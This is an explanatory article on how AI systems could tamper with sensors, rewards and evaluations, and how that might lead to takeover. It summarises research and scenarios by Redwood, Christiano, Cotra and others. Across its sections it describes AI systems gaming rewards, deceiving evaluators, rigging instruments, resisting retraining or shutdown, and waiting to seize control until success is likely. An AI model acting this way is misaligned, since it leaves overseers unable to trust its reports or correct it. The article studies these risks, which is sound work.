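# Sensor and measurement tampering in arguments about AI takeover

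## What is measurement tampering, and how could it lead to a loss of control?

Measurement tampering means interfering with how a measurement is produced so that the result looks good regardless of the facts, as when a driver winds back an odometer. In AI safety, the term refers to tampering by an AI system. For example, a program that is supposed to fix faulty software might instead rewrite the tests so that they pass.

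A measurement here is any reading people use to judge an AI system or its effects, such as a test score, a camera feed, an audit, a log or a rating from a human reviewer. Developers train systems on these readings and use them to decide whether a system is safe to release. Several arguments that AI systems could one day seize power depend on the readings going wrong, either because a system aims for good readings or because false readings hide what it is doing.

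### Proxies and rewards

Most measurements are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. People want software that always behaves as intended, but they can only check whether it passes a finite set of tests. A website owner wants satisfied users and counts the minutes they spend on the site. Both examples come from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a study by Redwood Research.

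Training uses proxies directly. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It makes the same adjustment whether or not the behaviour deserved its score.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues set a strict standard for a trustworthy proxy. They call a proxy "unhackable" if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can never raise the proxy's expected total while lowering the expected total of the true reward. They prove that keeping a proxy narrow by leaving some things out of it usually fails to meet this standard.

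### Where tampering enters

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out where an AI system could interfere with its own reward. Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent gains a point for every diamond in a goal area and loses one for every rock there. In the version that matters here, the reward program has only a partial view of the grid, much as if it looked through a camera:

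- observation: O = O(S; Θᴼ)
- reward: R = R(O; Θᴿ)

S is the true state of the grid, Θᴼ determines how the observation relates to that state, and Θᴿ holds the settings of the reward program. An agent can tamper by changing Θᴿ, which rewrites the scoring rule, or by changing Θᴼ beyond its intended range, which gives the unchanged rule false information. Everitt and colleagues compare the second kind of tampering to taping little pictures of diamonds to the camera lens. An agent may also collect undeserved points without changing either one if the programmer's rule rewards a state that nobody wanted, but they do not count that as tampering.

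They use "reward tampering" for both of the other cases. The term is clearer if reserved for interference with the reward itself, or with the process that computes and records it, and the picture on the lens is treated as another kind of measurement tampering. Roger and colleagues use "measurement tampering" more narrowly, only when a system purposely subverts several measurements together and those measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail by chance. The wider definition also includes tampering with a single gauge.

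According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. Altering the lens of the camera that feeds the reward program can meet both conditions. Their method can rule out such an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, so they claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have it. If the agent also steers by that camera, covering the lens deprives it of information it needs. Some designs remove the incentive under stated assumptions. For example, an agent that judges every plan by its current scoring rule gains nothing from a future rule that is easier to satisfy. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people who select for good-looking outcomes may end up with systems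 that corrupt the sensors.

### A factory with a bad gauge

A favorable reading can mislead people because the measure leaves out something that matters, the AI deceives a human judge, or someone has altered the instrument or the record. To see the difference, suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts, of which 30 are cracked and 20 others are brittle, and its gauge detects only cracks. An AI runs the production line, and the manager wants the gauge to read zero.

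| What the AI does | Cracked parts | Brittle parts | Crack gauge | A new brittleness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Removes the cracks, neglects brittleness | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rigs the gauge | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20, or 0 if the AI rigs it as well |

When the AI removes the cracks, the gauge correctly reads zero, but it was never built to detect brittle parts. The batch has improved, from 50 bad parts to 40, though by much less than the reading suggests. If the number of brittle parts had risen to 60, the gauge would still have read zero for a batch worse than the original, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues' standard forbids. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such results to the specification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A very good algorithm may turn a slight misspecification into a solution quite unlike the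 intended one. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies to tests of AI the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

If the AI rigs the gauge, the gauge shows zero bad parts while all 50 remain. When a proxy is merely incomplete, the remedy is to add a test, and a test for brittleness would immediately expose the brittleness that the AI had neglected. Adding a test may not help against a rigged gauge, because the access that let the AI alter one instrument may let it alter the next.

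An AI can deceive people even when every instrument works correctly. Suppose that the gauge correctly reads 30, but the AI falsely tells the manager in a letter that these are harmless scratches, and the manager approves the batch. That approval is itself a measurement, and the letter has corrupted it much as a picture on the lens corrupts a camera's view. A letter that contains nothing untrue but adopts the confident tone this manager likes is harder to classify, and is closer to exploiting a weak proxy. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and real schemes would probably mix methods. In one of the fictional stories that Roger and colleagues had GPT-4 write as test material, an AI with an impossible profit target forges the bank's website and sends the auditor a fraudulent email to make him trust the site.

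Redundant instruments offer some defence if they measure the same thing. Two crack gauges that read zero and 30 contradict each other, but a crack gauge at zero and a brittleness test at 20 do not. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the companion post to the Redwood paper, gives the example of two cameras pointed at a diamond. If the AI hacks only one, the footage conflicts, and the botched tampering leaves evidence that a failure without tampering would not.

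Roger and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn from such failed attempts. In their simplest dataset, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault, a "protector" and a "robber" act on the vault, and three checks then test for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness stays behind, and altered code makes the other two checks positive, so all three pass even though the diamond is gone. The researchers trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations to distinguish clean examples from examples whose checks disagreed, then tested it on cases where tampering had fooled every check. The classifier was the best method on most of their four datasets, but it did worse than one trained on the true answers, and on a dataset of programming solutions it did worse than the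 simplest alternatives. The researchers also planted the tampering themselves, so the experiment did not test the most important case, in which an AI has an incentive to evade the detector.

### Why one corrupted channel can do so much damage

People who oversee an AI system use measurements to train it, to notice when something has gone wrong, and to check whether a correction worked. If all three depend on a single source of measurements, corrupting that source makes all three fail.

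Suppose the factory AI's reward comes from the gauge. Every batch with a false zero earns a high reward, so training reinforces the rigging. The manager watches the same gauge for trouble and sees none. When a customer complains about broken parts, the manager orders retraining, but uses the gauge again both to reward the AI and to check that the retraining worked. The gauge reads zero, and the manager may end up more confident in an AI that has become better at rigging it.

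*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurements can mislead developers even when no instrument has been tampered with. It considers a model that works out what its grader, the automated process that scores its output, will approve. Such a model scores well in training and may also score well in safety evaluations, so developers can't use the scores to distinguish it from a model that does what they intend. Training against a bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward in that setting, not its preferences.

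The obvious defence against tampering is to measure outcomes through more than one channel. In the example, customers return broken parts by post, which the AI does not control. Roger and colleagues base their oversight proposal on this idea. They would give the human overseer robust and redundant measurements of everything relevant, and train the AI not to tamper with them. They acknowledge several limits. Overseers will probably have to judge most actions soon after they occur, perhaps within a week, so they would miss slower consequences. Some outcomes are expensive to measure twice. And where people cannot recognise good work until it is finished, as may be true of some research, an AI could quietly avoid doing the work well and go unnoticed even if overseers detected all tampering.

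### Tampering as the aim and tampering as cover

Arguments about AI risk give tampering two different parts to play. It can be the AI's aim: the system wants the reading. It can also be cover: the system wants something else, and the false reading keeps people from finding out. ("Wants" describes which outcomes a system's choices reliably favour. It implies nothing about feelings.)

The first factory AI rigs the gauge because its goal is a reading of zero. Another AI might divert steel to a project of its own, which results in thin parts that crack, and rig the gauge so that nobody investigates. The manager sees the same zero in both cases. If neither AI can tamper with the gauge, the first can get a zero only by making sound parts. The second may also make sound parts for as long as it has to, while it waits for a chance to resume its project.

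These two kinds of system are called reward-seekers and schemers. A reward-seeker wants high reward for its own sake, while a schemer behaves well in training to gain power for some other goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* draws nearly the same distinction between "terminal" reward-seekers, which treat approval as an end in itself, and "instrumental" ones, which seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification or gaining future influence. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use "reward-seeking" for both, since the two look alike while oversight is present. Their behavior diverges later, because the instrumental kind has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect what it cares about.

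### The step from tampering to loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

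Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems cause a loss of control by seizing power, by force or otherwise. People can also lose control without this. They may come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they cannot take those decisions back, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that they may also deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

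A rigged gauge does not by itself amount to a loss of control. The factory manager has lost a warning, but he can still shut off the power, and may do so after the first customer complaint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would also require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and deployment in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Tampering could be one such harmful use, but a single false reading is very little evidence that the other conditions are met.

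Measurement tampering could plausibly lead to a loss of control because a false reading lasts only until somebody repairs the gauge. An AI trying to preserve the false reading therefore has a reason to prevent the repair, and perhaps to prevent its own shutdown. A reader of the Redwood post raised an extreme version, in which an AI that runs a power plant takes over the world to protect the plant. The reply was that such a long campaign would have to start in the small part of the world the AI can affect at first, where overseers could measure the behavior and train it away. This would not work against an AI that escaped within a few actions, because measurements made after the fact would come too late.

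Some experts who find loss of control implausible expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Tampering matters to this debate because monitoring can do that only if its readings are accurate. An argument for takeover must still explain how false readings would lead to a situation in which people cannot intervene. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described scenarios in 2019 and 2021 in which people lose control of events while their indicators look good. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI trained on human feedback could seize control of its own reward.

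## How could people lose control while their indicators look good?

Paul Christiano has described two ways people could lose control while their indicators look good. His March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* concerns proxies and the institutions that pursue them, such as companies, police forces and legislatures. In a short story he wrote in 2021, AI systems seize the physical sensors that people built to watch them.

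### Getting what you measure

The 2019 essay starts from a limit on trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure easily and soon. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep the ones that work. But they can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nothing he does soon afterward will show whether the help was good. Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the goals people can measure and the ones they care about.

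Christiano uses crime as one example. At first, reducing reported crime and preventing crime go together, because a police force that catches more burglars receives fewer complaints. But a system that searches widely enough for ways to lower the count will find some that don't prevent crime. Christiano expects law enforcement eventually to hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe. Suppressing complaints is measurement tampering in the broad sense, though officials can do it without access to a sensor.

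The investors in his scenario are worse off than the citizens, who at least know when they have been burgled. The investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and want to use the profits to change the world. They rely on advisors to tell them the results, so an advisor who merely convinces them that they have had an impact does as well as one who delivers it. Eventually they are surrounded by manipulative advisors, and their wealth on paper no longer gives them control over anything.

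People notice some of this and respond by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. That works until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair. People then use trial and error for the repairs too, which requires its own measure of success. For example, a city might appoint an automated inspector to find hidden crimes, but somebody would have to score the inspector. Christiano also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

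Some readers asked what was new in the essay. Tobias Baumann pointed out in the comments that organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure and that people usually keep the damage within bounds. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and agreed that AI need not favour measurable goals. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default, because people could use AI to strengthen their own reasoning. The essay's argument depends on human reasoning falling behind. If AI advice improved people's judgement as fast as it improved everyone's ability to manipulate them, repairs might keep up.

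The essay's second part explains how the overseers themselves could fail. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would score well because scoring well is a good way to gain it. Giving more power to systems that seem nice would then reward seeming nice. Christiano compares efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system. These efforts work only while the suppressor understands more than its target. Once AI outthinks people, the suppressor has to be automated too, and its training may also lead it to seek influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, describes the result as measured objectives that keep looking good until oversight has been captured. During a war or a cyberattack, many automated systems might then fail together. Military leaders might issue an order, find it ignored, and discover that their emergency response depends on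 the same systems.

### The 2021 story

In the later story, which leaves out influence-seeking, training teaches the AI systems to make things look good to people, including people who investigate carefully. Researchers call this an *outer* alignment failure, meaning that the system adopts the goal that training sets, but that goal is wrong.

AI systems begin to run factories, shipping and investment, and to design military drones. People can follow what is happening at first, but soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so people judge by results. The company pays its shareholders, the products sell, the account balance rises, and the cities survive in simulated wars.

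Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial advisor puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter although it earned no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

For a time, people fix these problems fairly easily. When they discover a fraud, even late, they penalise the system responsible and train on the corrected accounts. The systems learn that a good report gains them little if an investigation overturns it the next year. People also check the city by satellite, audit the auditors, watch their offices and email for threats, and use a hundred other cameras to watch each camera.

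Factories now mostly make components for other factories. Chief executives can still discuss their companies because AI assistants give them talking points. People could shut everything down, but life is visibly improving, and a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. When theft and kidnapping by drone become a threat, new rules make the attacks traceable and the danger recedes, though hardly anyone understands the rules or the surveillance behind them.

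By this stage, machines build and install the sensors and carry the data. People who take a factory apart find robots whose purpose they cannot work out. To learn whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, they must ask another AI, whose training also rewarded the absence of trouble. Warnings used to lead to reforms, but people can no longer tell real warnings from invented ones. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem, but they cannot demonstrate it in a way people understand.

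Then the systems for detecting problems fail completely. Machines plant vulnerabilities in sensors, disrupt communications and destroy some sensors too fast for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with permanent images of good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and no report records any of it. The safeguards had prevented every kind of catastrophe except the kind that no instrument would register. If the machines had tried to seize power openly, the forecasts would have shown it and people would have stopped them.

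### Why more sensors may not help

How much the hundred extra cameras help depends on whether attempts to corrupt them succeed or fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tries to corrupt three sensors and has a probability of 0.1 of succeeding with each. If the attempts are independent, it corrupts all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. It is 270 times as likely to corrupt only one or two (probability 0.27), in which case the readings conflict and somebody investigates.

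Now suppose the sensors share a fault, perhaps in a chip that the same AI designed, and there is a 0.05 chance that the AI can use it to corrupt all of them at once. The probability of total failure rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.051, and the number of botched attempts for every success falls to about five.

| Number of sensors | No shared fault | 0.01 chance of a shared fault | 0.05 chance of a shared fault |
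|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

If the chance of a shared fault is 0.05, going from three sensors to ten barely reduces the chance of total failure. Cutting the chance of a shared fault to 0.01 makes total failure nearly five times less likely. In the story, the chance of a shared fault keeps rising because machines come to make every sensor and every link between them. The calculation also understates the risk because it treats each attempt as random. An AI that expects a penalty for a botched attempt would wait until it was likely to succeed.

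Christiano thinks sensors really improve only when people have new ideas about what to check. People can use existing sensors to help build new ones, but only by optimising something they can already measure. By the end of his story, people come up with new ideas far too slowly.

### If the systems want something else

Christiano also considers systems that generalise differently from their training. A model might care about the data used to train it, or to train a copy it identifies with. It would then only have to seize the hardware it runs on, not every sensor in the world. A schemer, whose real goal is something else, only has to make sure that people cannot take back the resources it controls. It need not corrupt any sensors, so people's instruments could remain accurate after they lose control.

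He expects either of these systems to fail somewhat earlier than those in the main story. He also thinks they leave researchers more technical solutions, though building or hardening sensors does much less to stop them. He acknowledges that some researchers would find his main story very implausible for this reason.

Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He thought a less united society might descend much sooner into open fraud and theft by AI systems. The story has a timescale of about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

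### Would something else happen first?

One reader asked why no inspecting AI exposes the plan, since it could earn a large reward by doing so. Christiano answered that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in terms people understood, people would already have trained systems to do that. The story therefore requires a plan that does not look clearly bad even after someone points out all the catches. It might depend on interactions between computer systems that are too complicated to follow and would take too much computation to simulate. The AIs do not have to be on the same team, because an outcome in which people are deluded suits many of them. Christiano called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

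This assumption is demanding, because an inspector that could not explain the whole plan might still predict that a particular sensor would give a false reading on a particular day, and people could check that prediction. A few correct predictions would distinguish it from inspectors that always raise the alarm. The story avoids this objection only if the corruption leaves nothing people can check until it is too late to respond.

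Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, thought other failures would come first. People might go collectively insane as governments and political factions aimed AI-written propaganda at one another, or safety researchers using AI to improve alignment might lock in a subtle philosophical mistake. Christiano replied that AI systems in the story are still good enough to screen what people read, and that senders would have to put down deposits or accept legal liability for manipulation. Dai then asked how a filter could distinguish a friend's honest attempt to change your mind from a patient campaign run by the friend's AI. Christiano had already conceded that the problem might be too hard for civilization to handle, though he did not think it especially hard in principle.

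Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, raised a different complaint in the comments on *What failure looks like* in 2019. He thought the post's language misled people into imagining an outcome without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, but he thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for example by rewarding actions predicted to lead to videos that people find acceptable. Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier warning that controlling what reaches the sensors can be much easier than making the world good.

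Christiano answered that most routes to corrupting sensors pass through stages that show hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but late. Shulman doubted that the world would stay for long between keeping control and losing it. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo the manipulation, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, the long, slow decline described in the 2019 essay may hardly occur.

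### The argument from agency theory

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the 2019 essay on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when a principal hires an agent whose knowledge and actions it cannot fully see. The agent can then earn "agency rents", which are pay above what the principal would need to offer an agent it could watch perfectly. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work done through agents, so that people who get twice as much done this way lose about twice as much and are still better off. He read Christiano as predicting losses so large that people end up far worse off than if they had never delegated.

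Hanson knew of nothing in the literature on principals and agents to support the claim that people do worse when their agents are smarter. Models in that literature typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents earn are still modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose people to run the kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ministers. He argues that anyone who says AI is different must show why.

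In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extreme rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans would have a competitor for the first time. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, which would shrink even as their wealth grew.

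Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature neither refutes the scenario nor supports it. It covers how much money an agent can extract, but not what the agent later does with it. If an agent uses its earnings to buy a gun and shoots the principal, the loss does not count as an agency rent. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and most models assume that courts will enforce contracts. In the comments, Hanson replied to their related claim that models of principals unaware of an agent's options teach little. He wrote that real agency relationships no doubt contain plenty of such unawareness. He argued that either unawareness about AI is very different in type or scale from ordinary human unawareness, or models of it would add something to the literature. He thought people who take the second view have a mild burden to build those models.

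Christiano's answer settles the charge about rents but makes his conclusion depend on events outside the agency relationship, such as war or a race for scarce resources. Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage includes actions hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, noisy information about outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. The young monarch is safe with clever ministers as long as some other adult can read the accounts, but in Christiano's 2021 story nobody is able to make that kind of independent check.

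### Losing influence without deception

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also describes a slow loss of control but assumes far less goes wrong inside the AI systems. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs that destroy their followers tend to die with them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and institutions could prosper while neglecting people. The paper's historical example is states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

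Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay, including its point that AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to oversee, but their account does not require its manipulative advisors. Each AI system may do just what its owner asked, and none has to seek power. The indicators could also be accurate. GDP could correctly record rapid growth, most of it computing infrastructure and other activity that serves no human purpose. It would then be like the factory gauge that correctly finds no cracks in a batch of brittle parts. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit that many of these systems have no external reference point for checking how well they serve people.

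Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas historically people have organised against technologies and redirected them. He expects mobilisation, backlash and differences between countries to change the course of events long before disaster. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion, so a defence in one area would weaken under pressure from another. This explains why resistance might fail, but neither paper shows whether it would. Jedlička also warns that the conflict over AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

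### Does proxy failure need help?

False indicators alone don't make a loss of control permanent. If a city's crime figures are false, its residents can still compare notes, vote out the mayor and hire someone else. Both of Christiano's accounts therefore add that people depend on the systems they would have to switch off, and that any country that switched them off alone would be at a disadvantage against its rivals. The 2021 story also requires every independent check to fail together. The account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require this, because people may see what is happening, for example when they lose their jobs to machines, but lack the bargaining power to stop it.

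These conditions might be easier to change than the flaws in any particular proxy. For example, an agreement between rival countries would let them slow down together. A city that kept human police officers could dismiss a faulty automated force without leaving itself undefended. Neither measure would make the crime figures accurate, but people could act once they learned the figures were wrong.

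Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Carlier and Davidson's work, raised the strongest historical evidence against the idea that bad proxies are enough to make people lose control. By Carlier and Davidson's account, societies have used more proxies and optimised them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has kept getting better. One explanation is that people are good at repairing proxies, in which case they may continue to do so. Another, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that institutions pursuing bad proxies still needed healthy workers and willing taxpayers, which limited how far they could stray from people's interests. We can't tell from history which explanation is right, because no economy has yet run without human labour.

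## Why might an AI trained on human feedback seize control of its reward?

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) follows a single model from training to takeover, whereas Christiano's scenarios involve many AI systems and a whole economy. She argues that human feedback rewards an AI for looking good to the people who judge it. Once the AI is powerful enough, the surest way to keep getting that reward may be to take control of how it is judged.

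### The premises

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, first to predict text and video and to imitate people working at computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. Some of the rewards are automatic scores, but human judgement is central. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Companies were already using each of its techniques in 2022, on a smaller scale and for easier work.

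She argues that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- **Racing forward:** companies keep training the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity.
- **The method scales far:** with larger models and harder tasks, human feedback eventually produces AI that can do frontier science by itself.
- **Naive safety effort:** companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against takeover.

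Cotra thinks it plausible that the method will scale this far, though she does not defend the claim. She assumes, without asserting, that companies will race forward and neglect the risk of takeover, to work out what would happen without special precautions. She makes no claim about what would happen if companies took serious precautions, so she would not be refuted if they did and no takeover followed.

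The story is also simpler than the future she expected. It has one giant training run, a sharp division between the laboratory and release, and a world that earlier AI has barely changed. She expected slower progress and more specialised models, but thought her conclusion would mostly hold despite these complications.

### Playing the training game

Magma tries to make Alex safe by correcting its behaviour. When researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they add similar situations to its training, penalise the deception and then test Alex with new opportunities to deceive. Cotra expects Alex to eventually pass every test the researchers can devise.

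By then, Alex knows that it is a model in training and knows what its evaluators like. Magma could hardly hide this from a model that receives constant human feedback and has to master AI research. Cotra compares Alex to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will affect who makes partner.

This knowledge helps Alex get more reward when the evaluators are wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by concealing this than by reporting it. She expects Magma's evaluators to have mistaken beliefs too. Alex could also flatter them, or improve what they notice while making worse what they don't. For example, it could make a supply chain cheaper from day to day but more likely to collapse in a rare shortage.

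In each of these cases, a model that always did what its trainers intended would earn less reward than one that plays the training game. The second model does whatever earns reward, even when it knows the trainers intended something else. Cotra concludes that honesty can at best tie with this strategy, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward.

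She does not think flattery in the laboratory would be a catastrophe, since students and politicians do much the same. She worries that training has not made Alex simply honest and obedient, and that Alex will take whatever strategy it did learn into the outside world.

In the *Appendices* on Cold Takes, the blog that published her essay, Cotra considers whether Alex would also tamper with the reward system while still in the laboratory. It might edit the logs that evaluators read, alter the scores they enter or bribe an employee. She considers this more speculative than exploiting human biases. People who discovered the tampering would see it as a serious violation and either penalise Alex heavily or retrain it, and good opportunities to tamper might be rare. But if Alex tried even once and succeeded, its reward would rise immediately and training would strengthen whatever had led it to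 try.

### What Alex would have to control

Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex and connects them to the internet. The copies design better chips, improve AI software and earn money to buy more computers, so they grow in number and ability. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. As in Christiano's 2021 story, the researchers have to judge by results, so they base rewards on crude questions, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

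Cotra thinks it natural to expect that Alex will keep finding creative ways to get reward, as it learned to do in the lab. What Alex must do to get reward depends on what it takes reward to be.

| What Alex wants | What Alex would have to control |
|---|---|
| A high number in Magma's records | The data centre that holds the records, including its defence against people who want to correct them |
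| Certain people entering a high number | Those people, whom Alex would have to hold and coerce, and anyone who tried to free them |
| Certain people believing that Alex is doing well | Everything they can see of its work, or their beliefs themselves |

If Alex wants people's good opinion, the result resembles Christiano's sensor story. Alex would give people fake logs and reports, which would be easier if it had written most of the data centre's code and designed most of its hardware. If it wants only the recorded number, it need not deceive anyone once it has taken control, because everyone could know the number was false and still be unable to change it.

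Cotra emphasises that an AI that took over in this way would be applying its training to a new situation, not failing to. Larger models usually do this more reliably, which helps when they have learned to avoid racist remarks. In this case they have learned to get reward, so she expects the danger to grow as models improve.

### When seizing control would pay

Cotra gives no formula, but a simple illustration shows how the incentive works. Let 1 be the highest possible reward. Suppose Alex earns *r* if it stays obedient, 1 if it seizes control successfully and *f* if it tries and fails. If its probability of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected reward of *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. That is more than *r* when

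*p* > (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If obedience earns 0.8 and failure earns −1, the threshold is 1.8/2, or 0.9. If Magma increases the penalty so that failure earns −9, the threshold rises to 9.8/10, or 0.98.

| Reward for obedience | Threshold if failure earns −1 | Threshold if failure earns −9 | Threshold if failure earns −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
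| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose obedience earns 0.8 and Alex's chance of success has reached 0.93 and is still rising. Under the mild penalty, Alex would try to seize control now, but under the harsh one it would wait until its chance passed 0.98. The harsh penalty would gain Magma some time but make a warning less likely, because attempts fail one time in ten at the lower threshold and only one time in fifty at the higher one. This is the reasoning behind Cotra's claim that punishing failed attempts selects for patience. A quick, successful coup would also prevent Magma from imposing any penalty.

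A penalty could still be enough if Alex's chance of success never reached the threshold. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends heavily on her assumption that companies keep making their models more powerful.

Magma could also give more reward for obedience. The threshold falls short of certainty by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), so for any finite penalty the incentive disappears only as *r* approaches 1. But Magma can't give Alex full marks for everything, because training improves a model by rewarding good work more than mediocre work. Evaluators also make mistakes and would sometimes withhold reward that Alex had earned.

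### If Alex wants something other than reward

Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would not be a reward-seeker. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people want companionship, money and prestige. Alex might likewise end up with a strange mixture of motives from its training that does not include a desire for reward. She argues that Alex would still try to seize control, because it could pursue most aims better if people could not retrain it or shut it down.

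A model like this could be a schemer, in which case tampering would serve to hide its real aim. It would try to score well in the laboratory because a high-scoring model is more likely to have successors that resemble it.

Alex might also want to help people. Cotra grants that this is more likely than an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, because helpfulness earns reward early in training, before Alex knows enough to manipulate anyone. But curiosity and a drive to work quickly also earn reward early. She also argues that a benevolent Alex would have had to flatter and deceive its evaluators just as an Alex with other goals would, because training would otherwise have pushed it away from that goal or from acting on it. Evaluators therefore could not infer its motives from its scores.

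Some people have told Cotra that models willing to do great harm should be as rare as human psychopaths. She replies that people could rebel without being psychopaths if a group that didn't share their values had near-total control over them.

The argument from other motives covers more kinds of model than the argument from reward, but it gives less specific predictions of what any of them would do. It is strongest for models with ambitious, long-term aims. In the inequality, *r* now stands for how well Alex can satisfy its aims while people remain in charge. A model with modest aims that its owners were happy to satisfy would have an *r* close to 1, so it would gain little by rebelling.

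### A perfect measure, seen through a camera

Alex learns to manipulate people because they make mistakes when they judge it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that has an incentive to tamper even if the people who reward it make no mistakes.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between zero and one, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn from experience what determines the reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

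- The reward equals the number on the box.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

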